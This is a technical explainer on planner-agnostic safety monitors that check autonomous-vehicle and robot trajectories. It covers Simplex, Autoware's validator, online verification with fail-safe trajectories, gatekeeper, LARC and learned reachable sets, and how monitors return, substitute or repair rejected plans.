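# Checking planned trajectories without knowing the planner: sending rejected plans back or repairing them in the monitor

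## Planners, trajectories and monitors that do not look inside the planner

In robotics, motion planning means working out where a machine should go over the next few seconds and how fast. In an automated vehicle, a component called the planner does this repeatedly as the scene changes. Planners have become large programs, and many now contain neural networks that nobody can read line by line. Engineers therefore often add a second component, the monitor, which checks each plan before the vehicle carries it out.

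When a plan fails the check, the monitor has to respond quickly because the vehicle is already moving. It can send the plan back so that a planner tries again, run a different plan, or alter the rejected one until it passes. The choice affects how far the vehicle gets, how safe it is, and how much software a safety engineer has to trust.

### From sensors to steering

*Planning component design* describes how Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, plans a trajectory. Perception software turns sensor data into a scene: detected vehicles and pedestrians, the positions of other obstacles, a grid of occupied and hidden areas, and the state of the traffic lights. Localization software adds the vehicle's own position, speed and acceleration. The planner uses all of this, along with a map and a destination, to pick a route, decide on lane changes and stops, and produce a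 trajectory. Control software then follows the trajectory by issuing steering, throttle and brake commands.

A path is just a line on the ground. A trajectory also fixes when the vehicle reaches each point. Here is an invented one, for a car that slows from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) while moving over to pass a parked van:

| Time (s) | Distance along the lane (m) | Sideways offset (m) | Speed (m/s) |
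|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 32.0 | 1.2 | 6 |

Autoware's trajectories usually cover ten seconds with a point every tenth of a second, so they have about a hundred rows instead of five. The vehicle never drives most of them, because planners commonly replace the trajectory with a new one several times a second. The later rows still need checking, because a plan that is harmless for the first second can lead the vehicle somewhere with no safe way out.

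The monitor runs at the end of planning, just before control. Autoware keeps it separate because users add and replace planning modules freely, and an independent check preserves a minimum level of safety whatever they install. If someone swaps the standard rule-based planner for a learned one, the same validator still runs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar layout in a commercial robotaxi, where a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that a generative model produces. That layer is not fully independent, because the foundation model behind the driver also supplies signals for validating trajectories.

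Learned planners make the monitor more important. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers systems that train one network to perform most of the steps from sensor data to a plan. According to the survey, the public evidence for their safety consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees, and practical systems will probably need a mechanism that constrains or monitors the network during driving.

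### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Guarding a complicated component with a simple one is an older idea than automated driving. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, was designed with factories in mind. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that never installed a process improvement that had worked on a pilot line, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change that code had halted production. They wanted a way to add new software to a running system without the risk that a fault in it would bring the system down.

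The standard defence against failure at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote. Voting makes upgrades difficult. If an engineer upgrades a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if the engineer upgrades a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex lets the controllers differ as long as each meets the same conditions on the inputs, the outputs and the physical plant's state, all of which can be observed. Sha and colleagues deliberately left the controllers' internal states out of these conditions so that programs with quite different designs could pass the same test. A trusted "safety unit" handles all communication between the new code and the rest of the system, so it can keep the plant in a safe state if the new code misbehaves. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues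 balanced an inverted pendulum by computer and invited the audience to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software as it ran, and the bugs could not make the control worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the same architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

A toy example from Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, shows the logic without the physics. A system has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a verified slow one, bubble sort. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, change or delete items. If it finishes within a time limit and a single pass through the list confirms that it is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, it runs bubble sort. The combined system always sorts correctly, even if the fast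 program rearranges the items at random.

The output of a sorting algorithm is easy to check, but there is often no way to tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct. Sha therefore tests only whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after the command. If it would, the machine carries out the command without proof that it is correct, and if not, the simple controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

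A trajectory monitor uses the same arrangement but has more information. A trajectory specifies several seconds of intended motion, which the monitor can test before the vehicle carries out any of it, while a single throttle command indicates little about what the vehicle will do next.

### What planner-agnostic means

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial named after the aviation engineers' term, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) want the safety mechanism to be "entirely agnostic to the underlying structure of the primary controller". Their mechanisms filter control inputs, but the idea also applies to plans. The monitor can be written as a function $V(\tau, c)$ that returns accept or reject, where $\tau$ is the proposed trajectory and $c$ is the situation: the map, the detected objects, the vehicle's own state and perhaps the last accepted plan. The monitor is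 planner-agnostic if $V$ takes no other argument describing the planner. Two planners that propose the same trajectory in the same situation then get the same verdict, even if one is a search algorithm and the other a neural network.

The "Supervisor" in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020), built for an autonomous race car, fits the definition well. It treats the planner as a black box and checks each trajectory against the perceived scene, tyre grip, the car's limits and the race rules. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) clearly does not fit, because it compares a trajectory with the planner's own written reasoning about the intended manoeuvre. The same trajectory can therefore pass or fail depending on the explanation that came with it.

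Other designs ignore the planner's algorithm but require more than a trajectory. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every behaviour component has to supply a fail-safe trajectory (a way to reach safety if things go wrong) alongside its main plan. The monitor in *Certified Control* (2021) decides by examining a certificate for the proposed action and does not interpret the surroundings itself. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) leaves its planner unmodified but needs a trajectory decoder and an overhead map that leaves out cyclists. These monitors can still fairly be called "agnostic" because they work with any planner that meets their requirements, though some existing planners may not meet them.

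A monitor can fit the definition of planner-agnostic and still have an error rate that depends on the planner. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for use with any planner. It draws the planned trajectory onto a camera image and uses a vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together, to judge whether the motion is safe. A statistical layer then sets the alarm threshold from past examples, all of which came from one planner, SimLingo. The statistical guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those examples. With a different planner, the monitor would still give the same verdict on any given image, but its error rate may change because the new planner makes different mistakes.

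Even the cleanest planner-agnostic monitor makes assumptions about what arrives at its input and what happens afterwards. Four of them matter most.

The first is a plan format that puts positions, speeds and times where the monitor expects them, in the right units. Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* starts by rejecting any trajectory that contains infinite or undefined numbers or has points too far apart.

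The plan also has to cover a long enough horizon. Autoware rejects a trajectory that is too short for the vehicle to stop in, and by default assumes braking at 5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the stopping distance is $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres, so a plan that ends after 25 metres leaves the last 15 metres of that distance unchecked.

A trajectory must also arrive on time, because at 10 m/s a plan that is one second old starts ten metres behind the car. The 2025 version of Autoware's *Planning Validator* treats a trajectory older than 1.0 second as invalid by default.

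The monitor also needs a bound on how far the controller can let the car stray from the plan. If the car can stray 50 centimetres, a plan that clears a wall by 40 centimetres is not safe. Autoware measures the gap between vehicle and plan while driving, but its default limit on sideways distance is 100 metres. That is too loose to be useful, so the integrator has to set a tighter limit.

The situation $c$ must also be correct. Stahl and colleagues state that their Supervisor assumes correct perception, which another function must ensure. If a monitor uses the same faulty scene as the planner, it will approve a plan to drive through an object missing from that scene.

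### What knowing the planner buys: PA-FaSTrack

A designer who does not look inside the planner gives up a tighter safety margin, and the bound on tracking error shows this most clearly. FaSTrack computes such a bound in advance, and its guarantee holds for any planner because the calculation assumes the worst case. It treats the plan as a target trying to escape and the vehicle as its pursuer, with wind and other disturbances also working against the vehicle. The largest distance possible between them is the guaranteed error bound, and a safe plan has to stay at least that far from every obstacle.

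Real planners do not flee from their own vehicles. Sahraeekhanghah (2022), in *PA-FaSTrack*, uses one fact about a common family of them: they build paths from straight segments, which the thesis assumes the plan follows at constant speed. These building blocks are the planner's motion primitives. Let $r$ be the position and motion of the vehicle relative to the plan, and $V(r)$ the worst error that can follow from $r$ (a different $V$ from the monitor's verdict above). The original calculation rests on the term

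$$\min_{u_s}\,\max_{d}\,\max_{u_p}\ \nabla V\cdot g(r,u_s,u_p,d),$$

where $g$ describes how $r$ changes, the vehicle picks its control $u_s$ to keep the error down, and the disturbance $d$ and the planner's control $u_p$ push it up. On a straight segment at known speed the planner has no choices left. The maximum over $u_p$ disappears:

$$\min_{u_s}\,\max_{d}\ \nabla V\cdot \hat g(r,u_s,d).$$

Corners need separate treatment because the direction of the plan changes abruptly there. At each corner, the method takes the set of all relative states that the current bound allows, rotates it by the angle of the turn, and uses the largest value of $V$ in the rotated set as the bound for the next segment. The bound predicted at planning time therefore grows from one segment to the next, and replanning brings it back down.

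In simulation, for a car-like vehicle following a plan at 1 m/s, the smallest guaranteed bound on tracking error fell from 4.8 metres to 1.2 metres. A path down the middle of a gap needs that clearance on both sides, so the narrowest passable gap on the first segment fell from 9.6 metres to 2.4 metres, not counting the vehicle's own width. The simulated car drove between obstacles where the original method would have wrongly ruled out every route because it had no information about the planner.

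However, the guarantee now covers only plans with that shape. A planner that produces curves needs a new calculation, and for the five-dimensional car model the offline computation took about six hours. PA-FaSTrack also puts its bounds in the planner's own collision checker, so it is not a separate monitor. Still, much of what it exploits is visible in the plan. A monitor can check whether a trajectory consists of straight segments at constant speed. A designer who wrote that requirement into the plan format, and rejected everything else, could probably keep much of the tighter bound without knowing which planner produced the trajectory. Planners would then have fewer motions to choose from.

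### Return, substitution and repair

A rejected plan leaves the vehicle without instructions, and the three responses differ in where the new ones come from.

Returning a rejected plan means that the planner tries again, with or without being told what was wrong. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer can brake when the learned driving system misses an obstacle. It can also pass constraints to a planner, which then replans around the problem. In the tests with braking alone, the car stopped safely and the run ended. In separate simulations with a planner that could use the constraints, a significant fraction of runs completed the route.

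Substitution means running a different, complete plan in place of the rejected one. Repair means altering the rejected plan, in part or from some point onward, so that it passes the check. *DriveVer* (2026) uses repair. Its small neural network gives a trajectory a safety score and computes a geometric correction to it, in about 80 milliseconds.

If the vehicle's next action keeps any part of the rejected plan, the response is usually repair. If it keeps none, the response is usually return when a planner has to produce a new plan, and substitution when a finished plan is already available. Four cases are harder to classify this way.

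Capping the speed of a planned trajectory is a repair, because it changes when the car reaches each point on its path. If the monitor limits the trajectory past the parked van to 6 m/s, with the car braking at 2 m/s² to reach that speed, the path stays the same. But after four seconds the car is 28 metres along instead of 32, and it has spent longer pulled out beside the van, where it may now meet an oncoming driver. A check of the original timing does not cover the new timing. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes an equivalent repair made one step later, to commands instead of the trajectory. Its guard replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one by limiting throttle, brake or steering.

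**Braking along the planned path.** Braking along a planned path can be repair or substitution, depending on which plan supplies the path. If the monitor keeps the path of the rejected plan and adds a stop, that is repair, and the monitor has to be sure that the path itself was not the problem. If the vehicle brakes along an earlier plan that passed its check, the response is substitution, because it uses nothing from the rejected plan. The current version of Autoware's *Planning Validator* has an option that falls between the two. It runs the last valid trajectory with a "soft stop", by default at 1 m/s². This replaces the rejected plan but also changes the speeds in the stored one, so the car drives a trajectory that no planner proposed. From 10 m/s such a stop takes at least 50 metres, which may be longer than the clear distance along the stored plan.

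**Picking a second planner's proposal** is substitution if that proposal already exists, and it requires only one more check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a recovery planner that writes its own trajectories when the verifier admits none of the main planner's proposals. The same verifier checks these trajectories, and running one of them is also substitution. But the recovery planner can also revise its trajectories. That loop is return, except that the recovery planner receives the rejected plans instead of the main planner, and it takes the time needed for fresh planning.

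**Switching to a stored plan** is the simplest of the four substitutions. In Stahl and colleagues' design, the planner produces two trajectories at every time step, one for driving and an emergency one that ends at a standstill. The Supervisor checks both. If either fails, the car follows the emergency trajectory from the previous step, which has already passed the check.

A monitor can also let an invalid trajectory through. Autoware's validator does this by default, publishing the trajectory and reporting the fault. A few checks override the default and trigger the soft stop when there is a sudden sideways or lengthwise jump between consecutive trajectories. With the other checks left at their defaults, the validator only raises a warning, so any protection depends on how the rest of the system responds.

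### Missed hazards and false rejections

A monitor can accept an unsafe plan, which is a missed hazard, or refuse a safe one, which is a false rejection. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a monitor that refuses every plan never misses a hazard, but it also prevents the vehicle from driving.

Researchers use the words "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Those who think of the monitor as certifying plans call it sound if every plan it accepts is safe, and complete if it accepts every safe plan. Those who think of it as a fault detector call it sound if every alarm is genuine, and complete if it catches every fault. Both usages are consistent, but a "sound" monitor may reject safe plans in the first sense and miss unsafe ones in the second.

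Marques and colleagues measured both errors on 15,321 moments of simulated driving, all from scenarios new to the monitor. They counted a plan as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision, and set the statistical layer to catch 90% of such plans. They tried two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 4.6% | 0.3% |
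| Qwen with the statistical layer | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos alone | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos with the statistical layer | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Qwen alone is nearly useless as a safety device. It raises few false alarms, but it misses about 2,370 of the 2,489 unsafe plans. With the extra layer it misses only about 260, but it also rejects more than 6,600 safe plans. Because safe plans are so much more common, about three alarms in four are false. Braking hard at every alarm would make the car undrivable and endanger anyone behind it, but the same error rate might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick second attempt at planning.

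These percentages also assume that somebody can tell which plans were unsafe, which in traffic depends on what other drivers would have done. Stahl and colleagues therefore set two limits for each test. The Supervisor must not raise the alarm before another vehicle comes within the car's braking distance, and it must raise the alarm before the point where even full braking would end in a collision with that vehicle if it held its speed. Between those moments, either verdict counts as correct. The Supervisor passed all 32 simulated scenarios and raised no alarm on recorded data from uneventful runs of a real race car. Stahl and colleagues concede that they set the intervals generously. A wider interval lowers both measured error rates even though the monitor is unchanged.

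## What a monitor must establish before a plan may run

In Stahl and colleagues' tests, an alarm counted as too late if even full braking could no longer prevent a collision. A monitor that looks for collisions only within the planned seconds can miss that moment. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary queue 70 metres ahead, and the planner proposes to hold that speed for three seconds. The plan ends after 60 metres without a collision, so the monitor accepts it. But the car is then 10 metres from the queue, and braking at 8 m/s², it needs $20^2/(2\times8)=25$ metres to stop.

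If there is no free lane to swerve into, this plan ends in an inevitable collision state, from which every trajectory leads to a crash. Longer plans don't solve the problem, since every finite plan has a last state. The monitor must establish that the vehicle can stay safe from that last state on.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, call the states with this property the invariably safe set. If $F(t)$ contains all the states in which the car touches nothing at time $t$, then

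$$S(t)=\{x\in F(t):\ \text{some way of driving from } x \text{ keeps the car in } F(t') \text{ for all } t'>t\}.$$

A plan's time-to-react is the last moment at which it is still inside $S$. In the example, that moment comes after 2.25 seconds, or 45 metres, if the brakes respond at once.

Computing $S$ exactly takes too long in traffic, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that follows from simple rules. One rule is a safe following distance. If the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car behind it, the gap has to be at least

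$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta,$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the car's own speed and braking, $v_b$ and $a_b$ are those of the vehicle in front, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. With the limits from their test drives (4 m/s² for the car, 5 m/s² for other vehicles and 0.3 seconds), two vehicles that both travel at 12 m/s need a gap of 7.2 metres. A second rule covers swerving into the next lane. Some safe states satisfy neither rule, and refusing them produces false rejections.

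### Predicting what others may lawfully do

Most road users move, so the monitor has to allow for where they might go. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) sets a standard called legal safety, which requires the car to avoid a collision for every movement that other road users could physically make within the traffic rules.

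*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) explains the choice of standard. A monitor that considers only the most likely behaviour may leave the car unable to avoid a collision when someone does something less likely. A monitor that allows for everything physically possible has to assume that any oncoming car might swerve across the road, so the car can never pass oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. Legal safety falls between these two standards. It does not rule out every accident, since another driver can still hit the car from behind.

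The monitor first computes a reachable set for each road user, which contains every state that the person or vehicle could physically be in at a given time. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s² will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further on after one second. After three seconds, it may have stopped after 10 metres, or covered about 46 metres if the prediction allows speeds up to 16.7 m/s. The stretch of road it might occupy has grown from 5 metres to 36, excluding the vehicle's length and any measurement error. TUM's *The accident preventers*, a summary by the university where the four researchers worked, gives the system's look-ahead as three to six seconds.

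The monitor then removes what the rules forbid. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road, exceed the speed limit by more than a set allowance or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. They must keep a safe distance when following the monitored car or merging in front of it. Pedestrians must stay off the road except at crossings, but someone already walking towards the road may cross it, and someone walking alongside it may step onto a strip at its edge.

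The calculation starts with an area that is too large and only removes parts of it, so leaving out a traffic rule makes the predicted area larger than necessary. The car then drives more cautiously than it has to, but the prediction still contains every lawful movement. An incorrectly written rule is more dangerous because it can remove lawful movements from the prediction.

### One verification cycle

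The monitor of Pek and colleagues receives the plan and a model of the scene. The model contains the lanes, the pedestrian crossings, the areas where the car must not stop, and the type and possible current states of every relevant road user. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. The monitor predicts the area that other road users could lawfully occupy during each short time interval.
2. It takes the first part of the plan and tests whether the car's outline stays on the road and clear of that area.
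3. From the end of that first part, it computes everywhere the car could drive, and discards positions that overlap with the predicted area.
4. It searches what is left for a corridor that ends with the car standing somewhere safe, and fits a trajectory into the corridor, first choosing the speeds and then the steering. The result is the fail-safe trajectory.

If $\mathrm{occ}(x(t))$ is the ground that the car covers in state $x(t)$, $L(t)$ the area that others could lawfully occupy and $Q$ everything off the road, the condition for both pieces is

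$$\mathrm{occ}(x(t))\cap\big(L(t)\cup Q\big)=\varnothing .$$

The test covers only the first part of the plan because the predicted areas spread so quickly that many reasonable plans would fail if checked over their full length. In the experiments this part lasted 0.6 seconds, the time until the next plan was due. The rest of the plan can go unchecked because by then the car has either a newer verified plan or the fail-safe trajectory to follow.

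If the monitor finishes both pieces in time, the car may drive them. Otherwise the car continues along the last pair that passed, which is substitution. The whole calculation took 177 milliseconds on average. The method works with any planner whose trajectories the car can physically follow, although step 4 means the monitor contains its own planner.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same combination of set-based prediction and fail-safe trajectories to driving decisions from a large language model.

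### Why the car stays safe when plans fail

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts parked somewhere it can remain. If the first plan fails the check, the car stays parked. If the plan passes, the car sets off with a verified first part of the plan and a verified way to stop.

A car following a verified trajectory switches to a new plan only if that plan passes. Otherwise, it continues on the old trajectory, which is still valid because the earlier prediction covered everything that others could lawfully do until the car came to rest. The same reasoning applies in every later cycle, so the car would still reach its safe stopping place even if the planner produced only dangerous plans, or crashed and produced none.

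This conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which Pek and colleagues state more prominently than others.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The car starts in a state where it can remain safely | It has nothing to fall back on if the first plan fails |
| The scene model contains every relevant road user, with correct limits on measurement error | The prediction leaves out places where somebody could be |
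| Other road users obey the rules in the prediction | Somebody may enter the space that the stored trajectory needs |
| The car follows its trajectory closely enough | It leaves the space that the monitor tested |
| The test also covers the moments between time steps | A collision can occur between two tested moments |
| Each new plan branches off the trajectory that the car is driving, and the check finishes before the branch | The car cannot switch to the new plan safely |
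| The stored trajectory survives a fault, and the controller can still run it | The car has no verified instructions |
| The stopping place stays safe | Lawful traffic may hit the stationary car |

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) stores the verified trajectory in redundant memory so that the car can still drive it if the computer running the monitor fails. Koschi places phantom road users in areas the sensors cannot see and predicts their movements too. The proof in the 2020 article covers discrete time steps, and the article refers to a separate method for the gaps between them and for errors in following the trajectory.

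The induction also requires the prediction to cover the whole stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which uses the same argument for a car with a limited view, uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise. From 15 m/s, that stop takes 3.75 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds at 8 m/s². Passengers prefer the gentler stop, but the monitor must predict other traffic for twice as long, and the larger predicted areas cause more plans to fail.

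The monitor assumes that everyone obeys the traffic rules, but people break them every day. When it detects a violation, it stops relying on the broken rule for that road user and tries to find a new fail-safe trajectory. It may not find one, and the proof no longer covers the stored trajectory, which relied on the old prediction. Pek and colleagues can still argue that somebody else caused the collision, which matters for liability but is a weaker claim than that the car will avoid the collision.

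### Testing with a planner that ignores other traffic

If the proof holds, the quality of the planner should affect comfort and progress but not safety. To test this, Pek and colleagues recorded traffic with a BMW 7 Series and ran the monitor offline with three planners on scenarios built from the recordings. Planner 1 used continuous optimization to avoid the most likely movements of other road users. Planner 2 was the same program but ignored other road users, to stand in for a learning system that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. Planner 3 chose from a discrete set of trajectories and, like Planner 1, took the most likely movements into account.

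In the first scenario, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. With all three planners, the monitor held the car before the junction until it could complete the turn. Planner 2 accelerated more aggressively towards its target of 8 m/s, so the car braked harder, at up to 6 m/s². It then waited at the junction for less than two seconds and turned safely.

In the second scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. Plans from all three planners failed the check in cycles two to four, and the car slowed along its fail-safe trajectory. Planners 1 and 3 then reacted to the pedestrian, but Planner 2 never did, so the car kept alternating between short verified pieces of Planner 2's plans and fail-safe trajectories. It still avoided the pedestrian and averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly more than the 6.09 m/s with Planner 1.

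The result supports the claim that the monitor can protect a car from a very bad planner, but the pedestrian scenario depended on a decision the researchers made in advance. The prediction's rules did not allow the man to cross in front of the car, and the researchers relaxed those rules for him because he looked inattentive. Pek suggests that a separate predictive module could make this decision in a real car, and safety would then depend on that module as well. The recorded road users also could not react to the simulated car. Althoff told TUM that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance, which is a broad conclusion from a handful of scenarios.

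Pek and Althoff also tested the method in a real car, with 127 drives on a closed track. Some drives used a deliberately malicious planner that picked random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. In one of these, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car. After seven seconds it switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 drives, although the moving vehicles and pedestrians were simulated.

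To find out how often the monitor would interfere in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and treated the driver's inputs as the plan. They made four trips and reported the one with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks on that trip, 101 failed. The two researchers examined each failure by hand, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

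| Cause of the failed check | Number | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---:|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a fail-safe trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle in front left the mapped area | 7 | No |

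More than half of the interventions were therefore false rejections, though they made up less than 1% of all checks. In the largest group, a missing rule led the monitor to predict that oncoming drivers would turn across the car's path when they would have had to wait. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. However, the planner was a competent human who had the right of way on most of the route, which made approval easy. A poor planner would presumably fail far more often.

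### gatekeeper: committing to part of a plan

Stopping is not always safe. In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) consider an uncrewed aircraft that maps a wildfire by following its edge. If the aircraft hovers, the fire may reach it. The safe response is to fly directly away, faster than the fire can spread. A backup controller is a program that takes the vehicle to safety and then keeps it safe.

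gatekeeper starts with the nominal plan, which may be unsafe as a whole or may demand movements that the vehicle cannot make. It simulates the vehicle following this plan up to some switching time and using the backup controller from then on. It tries different switching times and picks the latest one for which the combined trajectory passes the check. The vehicle commits to that combination and follows it until a newer one passes.

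Suppose a ground robot travels at 2 m/s, its sensors confirm 10 metres of free space ahead, and its backup is to brake at 1 m/s², which takes 2 metres. The planner proposes going straight on for eight seconds, or 16 metres. The robot can follow this plan for four seconds, cover 8 metres and still stop within the free space, so gatekeeper commits to four seconds of the plan plus the stop. If the sensors confirm another 2 metres of free space a second later, gatekeeper delays the switching time by a second, and the robot doesn't have to slow down at the original time. If they confirm no more free space, the robot starts to brake after the original four seconds.

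The check has to cover only a limited time. Let $B_k(t)$ be the states that the sensor data up to time $t_k$ show to be safe, and $C_k(t)$ the states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. A combined trajectory $p$ that reaches the backup set at time $t_{kB}$ has to satisfy

$$p(t)\in B_k(t)\ \text{ for } t_k\le t<t_{kB},\qquad p(t_{kB})\in C_k(t_{kB}).$$

The first condition covers the trajectory up to the backup set, and the backup controller keeps the system safe after that. This guarantees safety only if every state in $B_k$ is actually safe. In the wildfire example, the aircraft sees only part of the fire, so the calculation also needs a correct upper limit on how fast the fire spreads.

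Pek and colleagues compute a new fail-safe trajectory for each situation, while gatekeeper relies on a backup controller that engineers have to supply, so it needs fairly little computation while the system runs. In Agrawal and colleagues' simulations, gatekeeper was about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control, a common method that repeatedly optimizes a trajectory over a short horizon. Its main limitation is that some machines and environments have no suitable backup. Because gatekeeper replaces the later part of the nominal plan, it also performs a mild form of repair rather than only accepting or rejecting plans.

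### LARC: what happens between samples

A common way to check a robot arm's motion is to test its position at a series of moments, but the arm can pass every test and still hit something in between. Its elbow might be clear of a shelf at two consecutive tests and clip the edge between them. Testing more often shortens the gaps but doesn't remove them.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, check whole intervals of time instead. LARC encloses each part of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, at the position it has halfway through the interval. It then inflates the capsule by the furthest that any point on it could move in half the interval:

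$$b_\ell=h\sum_j a_{\ell j}\,\bar\omega_j .$$

Here $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\bar\omega_j$ is the highest speed of joint $j$ during it, and $a_{\ell j}$ is an upper limit on the distance from that joint's axis to any point on the capsule around link $\ell$. If the inflated capsule stays more than 10 millimetres from every obstacle, the real arm does too throughout the interval.

For an elbow 0.4 metres from a single joint that turns at 0.5 radians per second, a one-second interval gives an inflation of $0.5\times0.4\times0.5=0.1$ metres. If the capsule is 0.08 metres from a shelf at the midpoint, the test is inconclusive. LARC then halves the interval, which reduces the inflation to 0.05 metres, and tests each half. It keeps halving only the inconclusive intervals, up to nine times, and rejects the trajectory if any of the smallest intervals still fails.

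Feng and colleagues tried this on 160 simulated trajectories for a six-jointed arm. A motion planner produced half of them. The other half moved the joints from start to goal without planning around obstacles, so that some would collide. A separate program used the arm's exact shape to check for collisions 250 times per second of motion, and found them in 21 of the unplanned trajectories.

| Result of the sampled audit | Certified by LARC | Refused by LARC |
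|---|---:|---:|
| Collision found | 0 | 21 |
| No collision found | 112 | 27 |

LARC missed none of the 21 known collisions, but that is a small sample, so the proof is better evidence of its safety. The proof holds only if the capsules contain the whole arm, the obstacles stay still and the arm follows the trajectory exactly. Because LARC is strict, it also refused 27 of the 139 trajectories that had passed the audit, or 19%. The rate was higher for the planner's own trajectories, at 22 out of 80.

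Some of the 27 rejections may be correct, because the audit and LARC apply different standards. The audit checks for contact at sampled moments, whereas LARC requires 10 millimetres of clearance at all times. A trajectory that takes the arm 5 millimetres from a shelf passes the audit, but LARC is right to reject it under its own specification. The arm could also touch an obstacle briefly between two samples, though at 250 samples per second the contact would probably be slight. The remaining rejections would be false, because the arm stays at least 10 millimetres from every obstacle and only the capsule comes closer. Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 27 each explanation covers. Measuring the smallest gap between the arm's exact shape and the obstacles along each trajectory would largely answer this.

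Finer time steps would probably not get many more of these trajectories accepted. Feng and colleagues also ran a version that tested all 512 of the smallest intervals, and it rejected the same 27. Shorter intervals reduce the inflation for movement, but the capsules remain thicker than the arm. The finer version was also slower, taking a median of 801 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 82 for LARC.

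### Learned reachable sets

Reachable sets derived from physics and traffic rules grow quickly, partly because they include movements that are lawful but very rare. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set* describes work at NVIDIA that uses learned predictions instead. A neural network predicts several possible trajectories for each road user, with probabilities, from the lanes and the road user's past movement. The monitor turns these into a region for each road user and rejects any plan that enters one of these regions.

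A network's probabilities may be wrong, so the researchers adjust the size of the regions with conformal prediction, the kind of statistical method that Marques and colleagues used to set their alarm threshold. In the method's simplest form, an engineer takes, say, 999 past cases and calculates how much each predicted region would have had to grow to contain the road user's actual movement. For 95% coverage, the engineer sorts these amounts from smallest to largest and enlarges future regions by the 950th. If new cases resemble the recorded ones, the region will contain the true movement at least 95% of the time. A Bayesian filter also enlarges or shrinks the regions as the car drives, depending on how well the network has been predicting.

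On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, this approach considerably reduced false rejections while still catching unsafe plans. However, its conformal guarantee covers only a chosen share of cases on average, whereas Pek and colleagues cover every movement that the rules allow, including ones that nobody has recorded. The conformal guarantee could hold even if coverage were 99% on motorways and much lower at unusual junctions.

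The learned regions can also include behaviour that legal safety leaves out, and neither kind of region is always larger. For example, if pedestrians in the recordings often cross illegally, the network can learn to predict this without an engineer first relaxing a rule.

Using a learned region most affects the induction, which works because a stored fail-safe trajectory remains valid whatever other road users lawfully do. With a learned region, that trajectory is only probably valid, and the car relies on it when something has gone wrong, which may be when the network's predictions are least reliable. A 95% guarantee for one prediction also gives little assurance over an hour of driving, which involves thousands of predictions with related errors.

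The calibration depends less on the planner than the one in Marques and colleagues' monitor, because it measures how other road users behave, not the planner's mistakes. It still depends on the planner to some extent. Other drivers respond to how the car moves, so a more assertive planner may provoke behaviour that is rare in the recordings. A planner that keeps searching until a plan passes may also end up favouring plans that pass through places where the predicted region is too small.

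## Rejecting a plan and choosing what runs instead

After a plan is rejected, the system must still choose what the vehicle does next. Computer security researchers studied a similar problem in ordinary programs, where the simplest response to a forbidden action is to stop the program.

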